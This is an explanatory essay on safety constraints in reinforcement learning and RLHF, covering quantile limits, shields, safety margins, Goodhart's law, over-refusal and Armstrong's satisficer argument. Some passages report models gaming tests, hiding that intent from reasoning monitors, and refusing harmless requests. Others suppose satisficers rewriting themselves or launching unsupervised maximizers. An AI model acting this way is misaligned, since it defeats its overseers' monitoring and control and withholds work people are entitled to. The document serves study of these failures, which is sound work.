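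Their own method, TQPO, updates the multiplier using the quantile instead of the average, and estimates that quantile from the observed costs after each batch of episodes. An older method, QCPO, assumes a shape for the distribution of costs and adds an allowance to the average. The table gives the reward and the share of safe episodes for both.

| Task | Required share | QCPO | TQPO |
|---|---|---|---|
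| Fixed obstacles, predictable goals | 90% | 8.6, 92% | 16.1, 89% |
| Fixed obstacles, predictable goals | 95% | 2.1, 97% | 14.2, 95% |
| Random goals | 90% | 10.0, 91% | 14.4, 90% |
| Random goals | 95% | 3.5, 97% | 12.5, 94% |
| Moving obstacles, random goals | 90% | 0.33, 92% | 0.77, 90% |
| Moving obstacles, random goals | 95% | −1.43, 94% | −0.66, 93% |

TQPO earned more reward in all six settings, although it fell a point or two short of the required share of safe episodes in three of them. Part of its advantage comes from lowering the multiplier on the safety constraint sooner. Early in training the quantile might be 60, 45 above the limit, so the multiplier rises quickly. It then falls slowly, because even an agent that causes no harm is only 15 below the limit. TQPO compensates by taking larger steps down than up in that situation. With random goals and a required share of 95 percent,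 this correction raised the reward from 5.26 to 12.5, while the share of safe episodes went from 95 to 94 percent.

The agent therefore settles at its quantile limit, much as other agents settle at a limit on the average. Li and colleagues even prefer the share of safe episodes to be closer to the required share, so they count 90 percent as better than 92. A quantile limit sets a more sensible boundary, but the agent still settles at it, and the limit doesn't restrict how unsafe the episodes beyond the quantile can be.

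CVaR limits have had mixed results. When Sootla and colleagues used one in place of a limit on every run, it failed on a robot arm. It did fairly well on two driving robots, but a considerable number of runs still went over the limit.

### Harmless answers that offset harmful ones

A language model can meet a safety limit on average and still give unsafe answers. In a common training method, a cost model scores each answer, positive if it is unsafe and negative if it is safe, and training keeps the average score at or below zero. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of a model with two answers that score −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit although the second answer is unsafe.

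A model can meet a limit on average harm while still giving harmful answers, because exceptionally harmless answers offset them. Researchers who call this "safety compensation" found it in a model whose average was under the limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with the average limit made the model no safer. They propose replacing each answer's harm score C, which is positive only for unsafe answers, with max(0, C), so that harmless answers can't offset harmful ones. The weight on this penalty rises whenever a batch contains unsafe answers, and it never falls. Safe answers incur no penalty, so training on them optimizes only for helpfulness.

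Peng and colleagues compared this with the standard method on two small models. The share of safe answers rose from 76.7 percent under the standard method to 91.5 percent for Llama3.2-3B, and from 90.6 to 96.1 percent for Alpaca-7B. Both models also became more helpful. Average cost was a poor guide to safety. Under the standard method, Llama's average cost was −6.92, well below zero, but 23 percent of its answers were unsafe. The safe shares come from the same cost model that guided the training, so they may overstate safety. GPT-4, judging answers to a different set of prompts, rated only about 70 percent of the new models' answers as safe, which was still over 20 points higher than under the standard method.

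*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) defends the average limit by arguing that a limit on every answer would make training brittle, because training would have to focus on the single worst violation. Peng and colleagues' penalty avoids this by adding up all the violations, but it gives no guarantee for any particular answer, and between 4 and 9 percent of answers remained unsafe. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) surveys such approaches and describes another option, RAD, which limits the whole distribution of costs.

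### Keeping track of the budget during a run

To keep every run within its limit, an agent needs to take account of the harm it has already done, which an ordinary policy ignores. Sauté RL, the method of Sootla and colleagues, adds the remaining budget z to what the agent observes. It starts at z = d, and after a step with cost c it becomes

z ← (z − c)/γ,

where γ is the discount factor for cost. With γ = 1, z is simply what is left of the budget. While z is zero or more, the agent earns its normal reward. Once z falls below zero, the agent receives a fixed penalty at every step instead.

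Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty for exceeding the limit is infinite and some policy can avoid it, the best policy stays within the limit with probability one. Real training needs a finite penalty, however. In their double-pendulum task, raising the penalty to 100 reduced the number of runs over the limit, but some of these violations returned at 10,000 or more, probably because of numerical errors.

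In a task where the agent swings up a pendulum, agents trained with a per-run budget of 30 stayed within it in every test run, whichever of three training algorithms was used. Agents trained with a limit on average cost sometimes exceeded it. In harder driving tasks, agents trained with the per-run budget still exceeded it in a few runs. The budget in those tasks equalled the average cost of an agent trained without a limit, so a limit on average cost placed almost no constraint on training, and agents trained under one regularly exceeded the budget.

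The budget reading also helps agents use more of their budget. Without it, the double-pendulum agents cautiously left much of the budget unused and did the task considerably worse. An agent can also work with a budget it never trained on. Agents trained with 60 units performed about as well with 40 or 80 as agents trained for those budgets, though a few runs exceeded the budget.

Sootla and colleagues concede that a limit on every run can be too restrictive for some applications, and that their method doesn't prevent violations during training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that changing the starting budget on a schedule can reduce these violations. The guarantee depends on training going well, and a version of the method far exceeded its limit in most of the comparison by Tomilin and colleagues described earlier.

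### One grave act after a quiet stretch

A limit on every run still leaves the agent free to choose when to cause harm. If the courier reaches the last street without having hit anything, it may cause one accident worth 25 units there, just as it could have caused 25 scratches along the way. Budget tracking doesn't prevent this, since an agent that can see its unused budget can more easily use it. If the courier can also change speed during a run, and reward and harm build up evenly, it can drive fast for half of every run. Each run then causes exactly 25 units of harm and earns 20 units of reward, so the limit on every run no longer keeps the courier careful.

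Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, turns the budget into a limit for each step. If R is the remaining budget and T − t is the number of steps left, the limit for the current step is

τ = R / (T − t),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A second factor lowers this limit in dense or rapidly changing traffic. Before each step, a filter called a shield estimates the cost of the action that the policy proposes. If the cost is above τ, the shield replaces the action with a safer one.

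No step may use more than what is left of the budget, so the total can't exceed it as long as the estimates are right and a safe enough action is always available. But the limit rises after a period with little harm, for example if the courier has a budget of 25 for 100 steps, traffic is light, and the courier has caused no harm so far.

| Steps left | Limit for the next step |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 |
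| 50 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 25 |

On the last step, the courier may use the whole budget in a single act, which a limit on each step should prevent. The rule also works oddly for harms that come in whole units. If a scratch uses 1 unit of the budget, the shield blocks every scratch for the first 75 steps and then allows one at each of the last 25. A designer could avoid both problems by adding a fixed ceiling for any single action, regardless of how much of the budget remains.

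Tomashevskiy tested the shield in four simulated driving tasks under four kinds of traffic. The average collision rate fell by about 92 percent, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The only comparison was with the same policy without a shield, so the experiments can't show whether deriving the limit from a budget works better than using a fixed one. The results also varied a great deal. At the intersection, the spread between runs of the unshielded policy was larger than its collision rate in all four kinds of traffic.

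*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that starts from a fixed limit for each step and can tighten it but never loosen it, even after a quiet period. The paper stresses that its guarantee depends on the quality of the cost estimate, since a shield can block only the actions it predicts to be dangerous.

### Costs that look lower than they are

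Agents learn their cost estimates from experience, and an agent that picks the option with the lowest estimate tends to underestimate that option's cost. Suppose two routes both truly cost 25, and each estimate is independently either 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The lower estimate will be 23 three times out of four and 27 otherwise, so it averages 24, which is 1 below the true cost. With ten such routes, the chance that the lowest estimate is 23 rises above 99.9 percent.

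Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, looked for this bias in two standard constrained methods. During training, the agents' cost estimates were consistently lower than the true costs averaged over 1,000 episodes. Errors also spread, because each step's estimate builds on the next step's. As a result, an action that breaks the limit but earns a high reward can look safe, and the agent takes it.

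One remedy stores the unsafe states that the agent has recently visited and raises its cost estimates for similar states. This reduced violations while keeping rewards comparable to those of other methods. Adding caution only around known dangers sacrifices less reward than adding it everywhere, but it doesn't protect against dangers the agent hasn't yet encountered.

### How large a safety margin to leave

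A more general remedy is a safety margin, the distance between the official limit and a stricter limit that the agent is trained to meet. Suppose the designer estimates the courier's cost from test runs, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 2. Without any prior information about the true cost, an estimate of exactly 25 leaves a 50 percent chance that the true cost is over the limit. To be 95 percent confident, the designer needs

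estimate + 1.645 × 2 ≤ 25,

so the estimate must be at most about 21.7. The courier can bring its cost down to that level by driving fast in about 42 percent of its runs instead of half, which lowers its reward from 20 to about 18.4. The margin of 3.3 units thus costs about 1.6 units of reward, or half a unit of reward for each unit of cost, the same shadow price as before. For 99 percent confidence, the margin grows to about 4.7 and the loss of reward to 2.3.

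More testing reduces the reward lost to the margin. A single run of the equal mix has a cost of either 5 or 45, so the standard deviation is 20, and the average of n independent runs has a standard deviation of 20/√n. This error is 2 with 100 test runs and 1 with 400. With 400 runs, the courier gives up only about 0.8 units of reward for 95 percent confidence.

This calculation applies to a policy that the designer chose before seeing the test results. Choosing the highest-reward policy from many that appear to pass is riskier, because when more dangerous policies earn more reward, this choice favours policies whose cost the test underestimated. Suppose 20 policies all have true costs just above 25. Each has about a 5 percent chance of passing with an estimate below 21.7, so if the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent,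 the designer would have to lower the passing threshold to about 19.4, which would reduce the courier's reward by 2.8 units.

### A second test on fresh data

The designer can avoid the larger margin by testing the chosen policy again on data that wasn't used to choose it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) do this for language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*.

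1. They set aside some of the prompts for a final test.
2. They train the model on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to stay below the threshold. The multiple is several times the usual one, because training compares many candidate models.
3. They run the finished model on the prompts they set aside and compute an upper bound on its average cost.
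4. If the bound is within the threshold, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns no model, and the developer can fall back on an earlier one.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of returning an unsafe model is at most a level δ that the developer sets, if the errors are close enough to normally distributed. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, their method never returned an unsafe model. The final test didn't reject any models either, so the safe results apparently came mostly from the pessimistic limit. They also trained one model per method at each of five thresholds from 0 down to −12. Ordinary training without a margin produced models that violated the two strictest thresholds, −9 and −12, while their method met all five. With only one trial per threshold, this is weak evidence about how often either method fails.

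"Unsafe" here means that the average cost, as measured by the cost model, is above the threshold. A model can therefore pass with high confidence while giving some harmful answers, if its harmless answers offset them. The guarantee also assumes that users' prompts don't change after training. Prinster and colleagues point out that such methods can certify the models they produce but can't regulate an existing model that someone else trained.

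Some guarantees also cover the training period. With the method in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every policy the agent tries is safe with high probability. However, the agent must start from a known policy that is strictly inside every limit, so it needs some slack before it can learn safely.

### Margins for agents that learn from records

Some agents learn only from records of earlier runs. A common design trains a neural network to imitate runs whose reward and cost match two targets. If the designer asks for a cost of 25, the network imitates runs with a cost of about 25. The records may contain few such runs, and a small error in imitating them takes the agent over the limit.

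In *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) discard every recorded run that broke the limit, then relabel the rest as if each had started with a cost target equal to the limit. If the limit is 25, they add 20 to the remaining cost at every step of a run that cost 5. When the designer later sets a target of 25, the agent draws on all the safe runs, including those that stayed far below the limit.

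The method met the limit in 35 of 38 simulated tasks and earned the highest reward among safe agents in 20. Its average cost in the three groups of tasks was between 50 and 73 percent of the limit, so it usually stayed well below it. In all three failures, the task was for a robot to drive or walk in circles, and high rewards in the records came with high costs. The 35 successes also include some violations at individual limits, because each task's result is an average over three limits. One driving task counts as safe even though its cost was 8 percent over the limit when the limit was 20.

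Su and colleagues also tested whether a plain margin would be enough. They gave the older design cost targets of 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent of the limit in four tasks. In three of them, the agent was safe at every target, including 100 percent. In the fourth, a driving task, its cost was 1.85 times the limit with a target of 70 percent and 1.92 times with a target of 100 percent. The new method's cost in that task was 0.63 times the limit, with slightly more reward. A margin works only if the agent's cost follows its target, so a designer should check that lowering the target actually lowers the cost before calculating how much to lower it. (The paper also contains a safety theorem, but its printed proof bounds the cost only at slightly above the limit, so the experiments are the better evidence.)

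### A better limit or more pressure

People who think an agent should stop trying to improve safety once it meets the threshold have a good reply to these objections, which is that the designer should replace any limit that allows dangerous runs, grave single acts or unlucky estimates. A quantile or CVaR limit addresses dangerous runs, a ceiling on single actions addresses grave acts, and a margin addresses errors in the estimates. Once the agent meets these stricter limits, it can go back to maximizing reward.

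The reply refutes the claim that continued pressure alone would cure these faults. A fixed penalty of λ per unit of average cost is the same for a courier whose runs all cost 25 as for one whose runs half cost 5 and half cost 45, so it doesn't fix the averaging problem. It doesn't account for timing either, since one accident worth 25 units incurs the same penalty as 25 scratches. If an action's estimated cost is too low, the penalty on it is too low as well. Continued pressure does help indirectly when it keeps the agent far from the limit. A courier that always drives carefully has an average cost of 5, so an estimation error of 2 units hardly matters.

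The reply is weaker when the designer can't foresee what the agent will do within the limits. Each new limit prevents one kind of misuse, and the agent then maximizes within the remaining room. Suppose the courier keeps every run within 25 units and every action within 1, but does all its damage to the same garden fence because the shortest route runs past it. None of the limits above would prevent this. Radiation protection deals with a similar problem by restricting each person's dose, but a similar limit for the fence would require the designer to think of the fence first. An agent may also exploit blind spots in a learned cost model, which a stricter limit on the same score doesn't remove.

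Stricter limits can also be impossible to meet. If a rare accident is unavoidable however carefully the courier drives, no useful policy keeps every run within the limit. Peng and colleagues note that the usual mathematical justification for multipliers is likely to fail when the limit applies to every answer, because it requires a policy that stays strictly below the limit.

Finally, a better limit doesn't help if harm below it still matters. A courier that does exactly 25 units of damage on every run, spread evenly over time and across people's property, isn't exploiting anything, but it causes far more harm than a careful one.

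## Whether a better safety score means more safety

A safety score is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. The courier's designer cares about damage but counts collisions. The developers of a language model care about harm to people but train it on a cost model's scores. The case for pushing cost below the limit assumes that a lower measured cost means less harm. If that stops being true at some point, pushing further makes behaviour worse while the score keeps improving. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

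Suppose the courier detects collisions with a sensor on its front bumper. Driving backwards earns 7 units of reward and registers 1 unit of cost, but does 30 units of damage. It earns 3 units less reward than careful driving and registers 4 units less cost. Under a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of measured cost, driving backwards scores 6 and careful driving scores 5, so the courier drives backwards. Under a hard limit of 25, removing a unit of measured cost is worth only the shadow price, half a unit of reward. Removing 4 units is then worth 2 units of reward, less than the 3 it would lose, so the courier keeps driving forwards.

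A limit doesn't always give this protection. If driving backwards earned 9, the courier would give up only 1 unit of reward for a reduction in measured cost worth 2. It would drive backwards in five runs out of eleven and fast in the other six, with a measured cost of exactly 25 and about 38 units of real damage. A binding limit also gives the courier a reason to fool its sensor, because a lower reading lets it drive fast more often. This incentive disappears only when the limit doesn't bind and the penalty per unit of measured cost is zero.

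### Three possible answers

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of a proxy that works well until a model optimizes it hard. In the example, a language model can answer a prompt in three ways.

| Answer | Base probability | Chance that it is acceptable | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
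| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy gives a weight of 60 percent to acceptability and 40 percent to an irrelevant feature that answer C has a lot of. On ordinary answers, its correlation with acceptability is 0.88, which would please a developer who checked it. The base model's answers are acceptable 74.3 percent of the time, but an agent that maximizes the proxy always gives answer C, which is acceptable only 40 percent of the time.

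An agent that samples from the base model among answers scoring at least 0.6 does much better, giving answer A in 49 cases out of 51 and an acceptable answer about 88 percent of the time. But if the developer raises the threshold to 0.63, only answer C passes and the agent fails again. A threshold therefore helps only if it is below the score at which the proxy becomes unreliable, and the developer can't find that score from the proxy's scores alone.

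Training usually applies pressure more gradually. Under the usual penalty for diverging from the base model, a smaller β means more pressure.

| β | Average proxy score | Chance of an acceptable answer |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Close to 0 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table, but acceptability peaks at about 0.86 and then falls sharply. After β = 0.03, the proxy score rises by another 0.02 while acceptability drops by 0.46.

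### A rule for when to stop

How often this happens depends on the task and the proxy. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues paired true rewards with proxies of varying accuracy in thousands of small simulated environments, such as grids and tree-shaped mazes. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, optimizing the proxy harder first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the rest, the true reward ended at its peak.

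Their explanation is geometric and, like the proof by Fan and colleagues, describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The true reward and the proxy are two directions in the space of these frequencies, with an angle θ between them. Training first moves the policy straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is less than 90 degrees. Eventually the policy reaches an edge of the set of frequencies that policies can achieve and has to move along it. Each new edge turns the policy further away from the proxy's direction.

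If a step makes an angle φ with the proxy, it may make an angle as large as φ + θ with the true reward. Once that sum exceeds 90 degrees, the step could lower the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop training as soon as

cos φ < sin θ,

where cos φ is the proxy gain per unit of movement, as a share of the largest possible gain. If the designer believes that θ is at most 30 degrees, training should stop when the rate of gain falls below half its maximum. For a better proxy, with θ at 10 degrees, it can continue until the rate falls below about 17 percent.

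The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the proxy was accurate. The rule stops when any true reward within the angle θ might fall, even if most would still rise. Its guarantee holds only if the real angle is no larger than the designer's estimate of θ.

This stopping point is independent of how much harm a designer will tolerate. Suppose the designer sets a limit of 25 units of measured harm. If the measure stays reliable down to 10, lowering it from 25 to 10 can still improve safety. If it is reliable only down to 30, meeting the limit already requires pushing the measure into a range where it is unreliable.

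### Holding each score in its useful range

Developers often train language models on several scores at once, and each score may stop being useful at a different point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues presented what they believed was the first study of this problem. They propose finding the point where each score stops being useful, which they call a proxy point, and holding the score there.

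The experiment used GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the wording of the model's line matched the original line, and the other measured whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. Human ratings are expensive, so the experiment used an average of several other automatic measures of the text's quality and variety in their place.

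To find the turning points, they trained the model on one score at a time and tracked this quality measure, which rose and then fell both times. Because the two scores are correlated, they also fitted a surface to the results of all the runs and took its highest point. The two targets at that point differed from the separate turning points and worked better in training.

They then compared several ways of using the targets.

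| Method | What the model maximizes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | A weighted sum of both scores, while staying close to the original model | Worse than the two best methods |
| Upper limits | A weighted sum, with each score at or below its target | Unstable training, worse than the two best methods |
| Lower limits | Closeness to the original model, with each score at or above its target | Second best at the end |
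| Exact targets | Closeness to the original model, with each score at its target | Best by a small margin |

The comparison looks fair, because the fixed-weight method had as many preliminary runs to choose its weights as the other methods had to find the targets. When Moskovitz and colleagues trained for three times as long, exact targets also held up better than fixed weights.

The difference between the last two methods matters for whether to stop at a threshold. Under a lower limit, the multiplier falls to zero once a score has reached its target, so training no longer pushes that score up. Yet the intent score kept rising past its target, apparently because of the other pressures in training, and Moskovitz and colleagues suspect that this is why the method did slightly worse. With exact targets, the multiplier can become negative and push a score back down. This makes sense here because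 the excess score is no real improvement, whereas a negative multiplier on cost would reward the courier for causing harm, as in the boundary-seeking method of Fan and colleagues.

Accurate targets were important. When Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10 percent too low, quality improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower point. When they set them 10 percent too high, the model pushed both scores beyond their useful range and quality suffered. They also found a way to search for the targets within a single training run. This saved a lot of computation, although in this problem a first guess had a fair chance of being close. Every version of the method needs some access to the true measure of quality, if only through occasional checks.

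This is one small study, and neither of its two scores measures safety. Constrained training can also be hard to get right in larger models. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning* that methods that alternate between updating a model and updating its multipliers often fail to converge.

### When the pressure ends too late

A more recent experiment shows that training can still go badly when a reward is dropped once its threshold is met. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained language models to solve mathematics problems, with a second reward for answers shorter than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In one version, modelled on Moskovitz and colleagues' work, a multiplier rewarded brevity until half of the answers were short. The threshold seems reasonable, since short correct solutions exist.

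The multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued on correctness alone for the rest of the 500 steps. Even so, the models ended up giving almost only short answers, averaging nine tokens. The smaller model solved 14 percent of the problems in at least one of four attempts, no more than before training. A model trained only on correctness throughout solved 48 percent.

A short answer always earns the reward for brevity, but a serious attempt at a solution is only sometimes correct. Li and colleagues prove, for an idealized version of training with three possible actions, that if two rewards count equally and one is easier to earn, the model ends up with the behaviour that favours the easier reward, whatever its initial behaviour. In the experiment, the model had probably almost stopped writing full solutions by the time the pressure ended, so it had few correct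 ones to learn from.

Their own method gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct. A wrong answer earns 0, a correct long one 0.5 and a correct short one 1. Trained this way, the smaller model solved 45 percent of the problems, with answers a third shorter than those of the model trained on correctness alone. Putting correctness before brevity mattered more here than the point at which one of the rewards stopped increasing.

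### Thresholds applied while the model writes

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* presents SITAlign, a method that avoids this kind of lasting damage by leaving the model unchanged. SITAlign enforces its thresholds while the model writes an answer, so a developer can change them for each user or task without retraining.

At each step, SITAlign proceeds as follows.

1. It takes the ten tokens that the language model is most likely to write next.
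2. For each one, it estimates the helpfulness and harmlessness of the finished answer by letting a model complete it and scoring the result.
3. It calculates how much weight harmlessness needs for the expected score to reach the threshold. An exact calculation would take too long, so it uses an approximation.
4. It raises the probability of tokens with a high weighted score and picks the next token from the result.

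To choose the threshold, the researchers sorted a model's answers by harmlessness score, from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which ones were harmless. GPT-4 approved over 90 percent of the answers that scored −12 or more. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* takes this as evidence that reaching −12 is enough. But up to one in ten of those answers may still be harmful, which would be too many for some uses.

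The paper proves two bounds on how far SITAlign falls short of an ideal version. The first limits the loss from its estimates of the finished answers, and is tightest when the ideal version stays close to the original model. The second limits the loss from approximating the weights, a loss that disappears if no threshold binds. Both bounds apply to a combination of the scores that SITAlign optimizes, so they don't limit harm that those scores miss.

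In the main test, GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of a baseline model. SITAlign's win-or-tie rate on helpfulness was 22.3 percent higher than that of a rival method that maximizes a weighted sum of the scores. The rival did better on harmlessness, so SITAlign traded some harmlessness for helpfulness. The harmlessness requirement was also mild, since answers had to win or tie only half of the time.

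In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off as the threshold rose, while helpfulness fell. This supports the idea of a saturation point. Harmlessness never got worse, so the result doesn't show over-optimization, and the paper leaves open whether thresholds would prevent it.

### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot's refusal is almost certain to count as harmless, so a model that refused every request would get an excellent harmlessness score despite being useless. A model under constant pressure to be harmless may therefore learn to refuse requests that would do no damage, a familiar problem that developers call over-refusal.

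In an example from *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, a model trained only for harmlessness was asked which tools one would need to dismember a body, and it replied with only a few words of alarm. SITAlign also declined, but it suggested asking a funeral director or medical examiner about legal ways to deal with human remains. The request was suspicious, but the same alarmed response would be unhelpful to a medical student or crime novelist with a legitimate question.

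Not all over-refusal comes from a bad measure. Gans considers a system that can show an answer or reject it and try again. An acceptable answer is worth 1, an unacceptable one −c, and a rejection −d. If q is the chance that an answer is acceptable, the system should show it when q − c(1 − q) ≥ −d, that is, when

q ≥ (c − d) / (1 + c).

If d is 0.5 and a bad answer does three times as much harm as a good one does good (c = 3), the cut-off is 0.625, and only answer A in the earlier example passes. If c is 19 instead, the cut-off rises to 0.925 and the system rejects all three answers, including one that is acceptable nine times out of ten. That is the right decision if bad answers are that harmful, as they might be for questions about explosives. For a question about gardening, it would be over-refusal, even if the estimate of q were perfectly accurate.

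Gans recommends putting such judgements into a cut-off at the time of use and keeping them out of the model's training where possible. A developer can lower a cut-off in a minute. Training that strongly favours one balance between harmlessness and helpfulness makes the model write mostly answers that suit that balance, and a later filter can't select helpful answers that the model has almost stopped writing. The advice applies only if the system has time to write several answers and choose among them.

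### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

A safety score can also improve because a model has become better at hiding its behaviour. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that took shortcuts on programming tasks, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem, and often stated its intention to do so in its reasoning. When the researchers strongly penalized these statements, the model learned to leave them out but kept taking shortcuts.

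Counting only the admitted shortcuts would have suggested a large gain in safety. In their survey, Wang and colleagues attribute this kind of problem to the way a score compresses many behaviours into one number. The score can't distinguish between some behaviours that differ greatly in value, so training favours whichever of them is easiest. A penalty on written reasoning, for example, treats a model that avoids a shortcut the same as one that takes it without saying so. Baker and colleagues recommend against putting strong training pressure directly on a model's written reasoning.

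A threshold would have removed the incentive to lower the count of admitted shortcuts once that count was low enough, but the model could also have reached the threshold by not admitting the shortcuts it took. The case is therefore more an argument against using this count as a target at all than an argument for stopping at a particular value.

### A better measure

People who want safety to keep improving past the threshold can reply that these failures come from bad measures, and that continued pressure is justified when the measure is accurate. Gans proves that when the score equals the true chance of an acceptable answer, training towards it never lowers the expected value of the model's answers, however strong the pressure. The proof assumes that an answer more likely to be acceptable is never worth less than one less likely to be. In the example with three answers, the average value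 would rise steadily from 0.743 towards 0.9, the best possible.

The maximizer can also choose the best answer with an imperfect proxy. If the proxy gave acceptability a weight of 62 percent instead of 60, answer A would score 0.634 and answer C 0.628, and the maximizer would switch from the worst answer to the best. But a developer could hardly see the difference in advance, because on ordinary answers this change raises the correlation between the proxy and acceptability only from 0.88 to 0.90.

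There is some evidence that better measures help. Karwowski and colleagues cite work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton on language models, in which true quality declined less when the reward model was larger or had more training data. Li and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that combining several reward models reduces the exploitation of errors but doesn't eliminate it, because the models share systematic errors.

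Developers can also make a safety classifier less accurate by penalizing missed harms more than false alarms during training. If missed harms count nine times as much, an ideal classifier would report a 10 percent chance of harm as 50 percent, because 9 × 0.1 equals the 0.9 chance of no harm. In principle this loses no information, since a cut-off at 50 percent on this scale rejects the same answers as a cut-off at 10 percent on the original one. But training methods also discourage extreme predictions, and Gans argues that the extra weight can then blur the difference between fairly safe and fairly dangerous answers. Changing the cut-off later can't restore that difference. Developers can instead train the classifier to report plain probabilities and set a strict cut-off. The argument depends on how large the weights are relative to the other pressures in training, so it doesn't hold in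 every case.

A more accurate measure may still fail once a model starts to optimize it, because training leads the model to behaviour nobody has tested the measure on. Wang and colleagues add that updating the evaluator along with the model doesn't necessarily fix this, since the two can develop the same blind spots. A developer who wants to keep optimizing past the threshold therefore needs a second measure that plays no part in training, such as fresh human ratings or written reasoning that training doesn't penalize. The developer has good reason to continue as long as both measures improve, but should stop if only the trained score does, whether or not the model has met the threshold.

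## Whether an agent content with good enough stays limited

A courier agent that accepts a reward of 15 has no reason to drive faster, but if it can rewrite its own program or write a new one, it can also reach 15 by putting a maximizer in charge of the deliveries. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong argued that agents built to settle for enough may therefore be about as dangerous as agents that always try for more.

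### From satisficer to maximizer

Armstrong's satisficer is content once its expected utility reaches a set level. If each paperclip is worth 1 unit of utility and the target is 9, it can stop when it is 90 percent sure it has made ten.

1. The satisficer accepts any course of action that brings its expected utility up to the target.
2. A maximizer with the same utility function would do at least as well in its place, because it always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't.
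3. So if the satisficer has any strategy that meets the target, turning itself into a maximizer meets the target too.
4. An agent that can already improve itself would find this change simple, while the strategy may be complicated. Becoming a maximizer is then the easier route.

The argument applies only to agents that accept any option whose expected utility is above the target. A reader of Armstrong's post gave the example of a gamble with a 10^−100 chance of producing 10^101 paperclips. The expected number is 10, so a satisficer with a target of 9 would accept the gamble. An agent that maximizes a utility capped at 9 paperclips would reject it and make 9 paperclips, so an uncapped maximizer would be a bad replacement for that agent.

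The claim that a maximizer does at least as well seems fairly safe. Armstrong allows an exception when others punish an agent just for being a maximizer. Another reader suggested that modest demands often succeed where an attempt to take over the world would arouse opposition. But a maximizer that foresees opposition can make modest demands too. It does worse only if people can inspect its program and punish it for what they find.

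A satisficer that would accept becoming a maximizer need not prefer it, because if it already meets its target, both options are good enough. Armstrong's post credits a reader with a case in which only becoming a maximizer meets the target. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down, she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, so she can expect (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5. A maximizer would turn down the nine and could expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, so Sally rewrites herself as a maximizer to meet her target.

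Sally wouldn't have to rewrite herself if she could commit to a whole plan before the toss, but she would still have to act exactly as a maximizer does, because nine is the most anyone can expect from this game. With a target of 8.5, she could stay as she is. The case is therefore mainly a reason to avoid targets close to the best possible result, such as a target of 20 for the courier under a cost limit of 25.

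### What self-modification costs

The last step assumes that becoming a maximizer is easy. Suppose instead that rewriting its program would reduce the courier's reward by 10 units per run, averaged over its working life. Ignoring the cost limit for now, a maximizing courier would drive fast and earn 30 units, or 20 after the loss. That is still above the target of 15, so the courier would accept the rewrite. A satisficer doesn't rank options that meet its target, so a loss rules out an option only if it brings the total below the target. Here the loss would have to exceed 15 units.

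Effort matters more if the agent examines easy options first and stops at the first good one, as in Simon's rule. The courier already knows how to mix careful and fast driving, so it would probably stop there and never consider a new program. Armstrong's argument is stronger for hard tasks, the ones people most want capable agents for, because the agent has no plan yet and a more powerful program might find one.

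A ban on self-modification wouldn't be enough either. Readers of Armstrong's post pointed out that a satisficer could build a separate maximizer to gather resources, and that this maximizer might keep running unsupervised after the satisficer had reached its target. *Mild optimization*, a reference article on agents that don't try too hard, adds that smaller changes are possible too. In many places in a program, a step that takes the highest-ranked solution is as easy to write as one that takes a random good solution, and a satisficer has no reason to avoid adding these maximizing steps one at a time.

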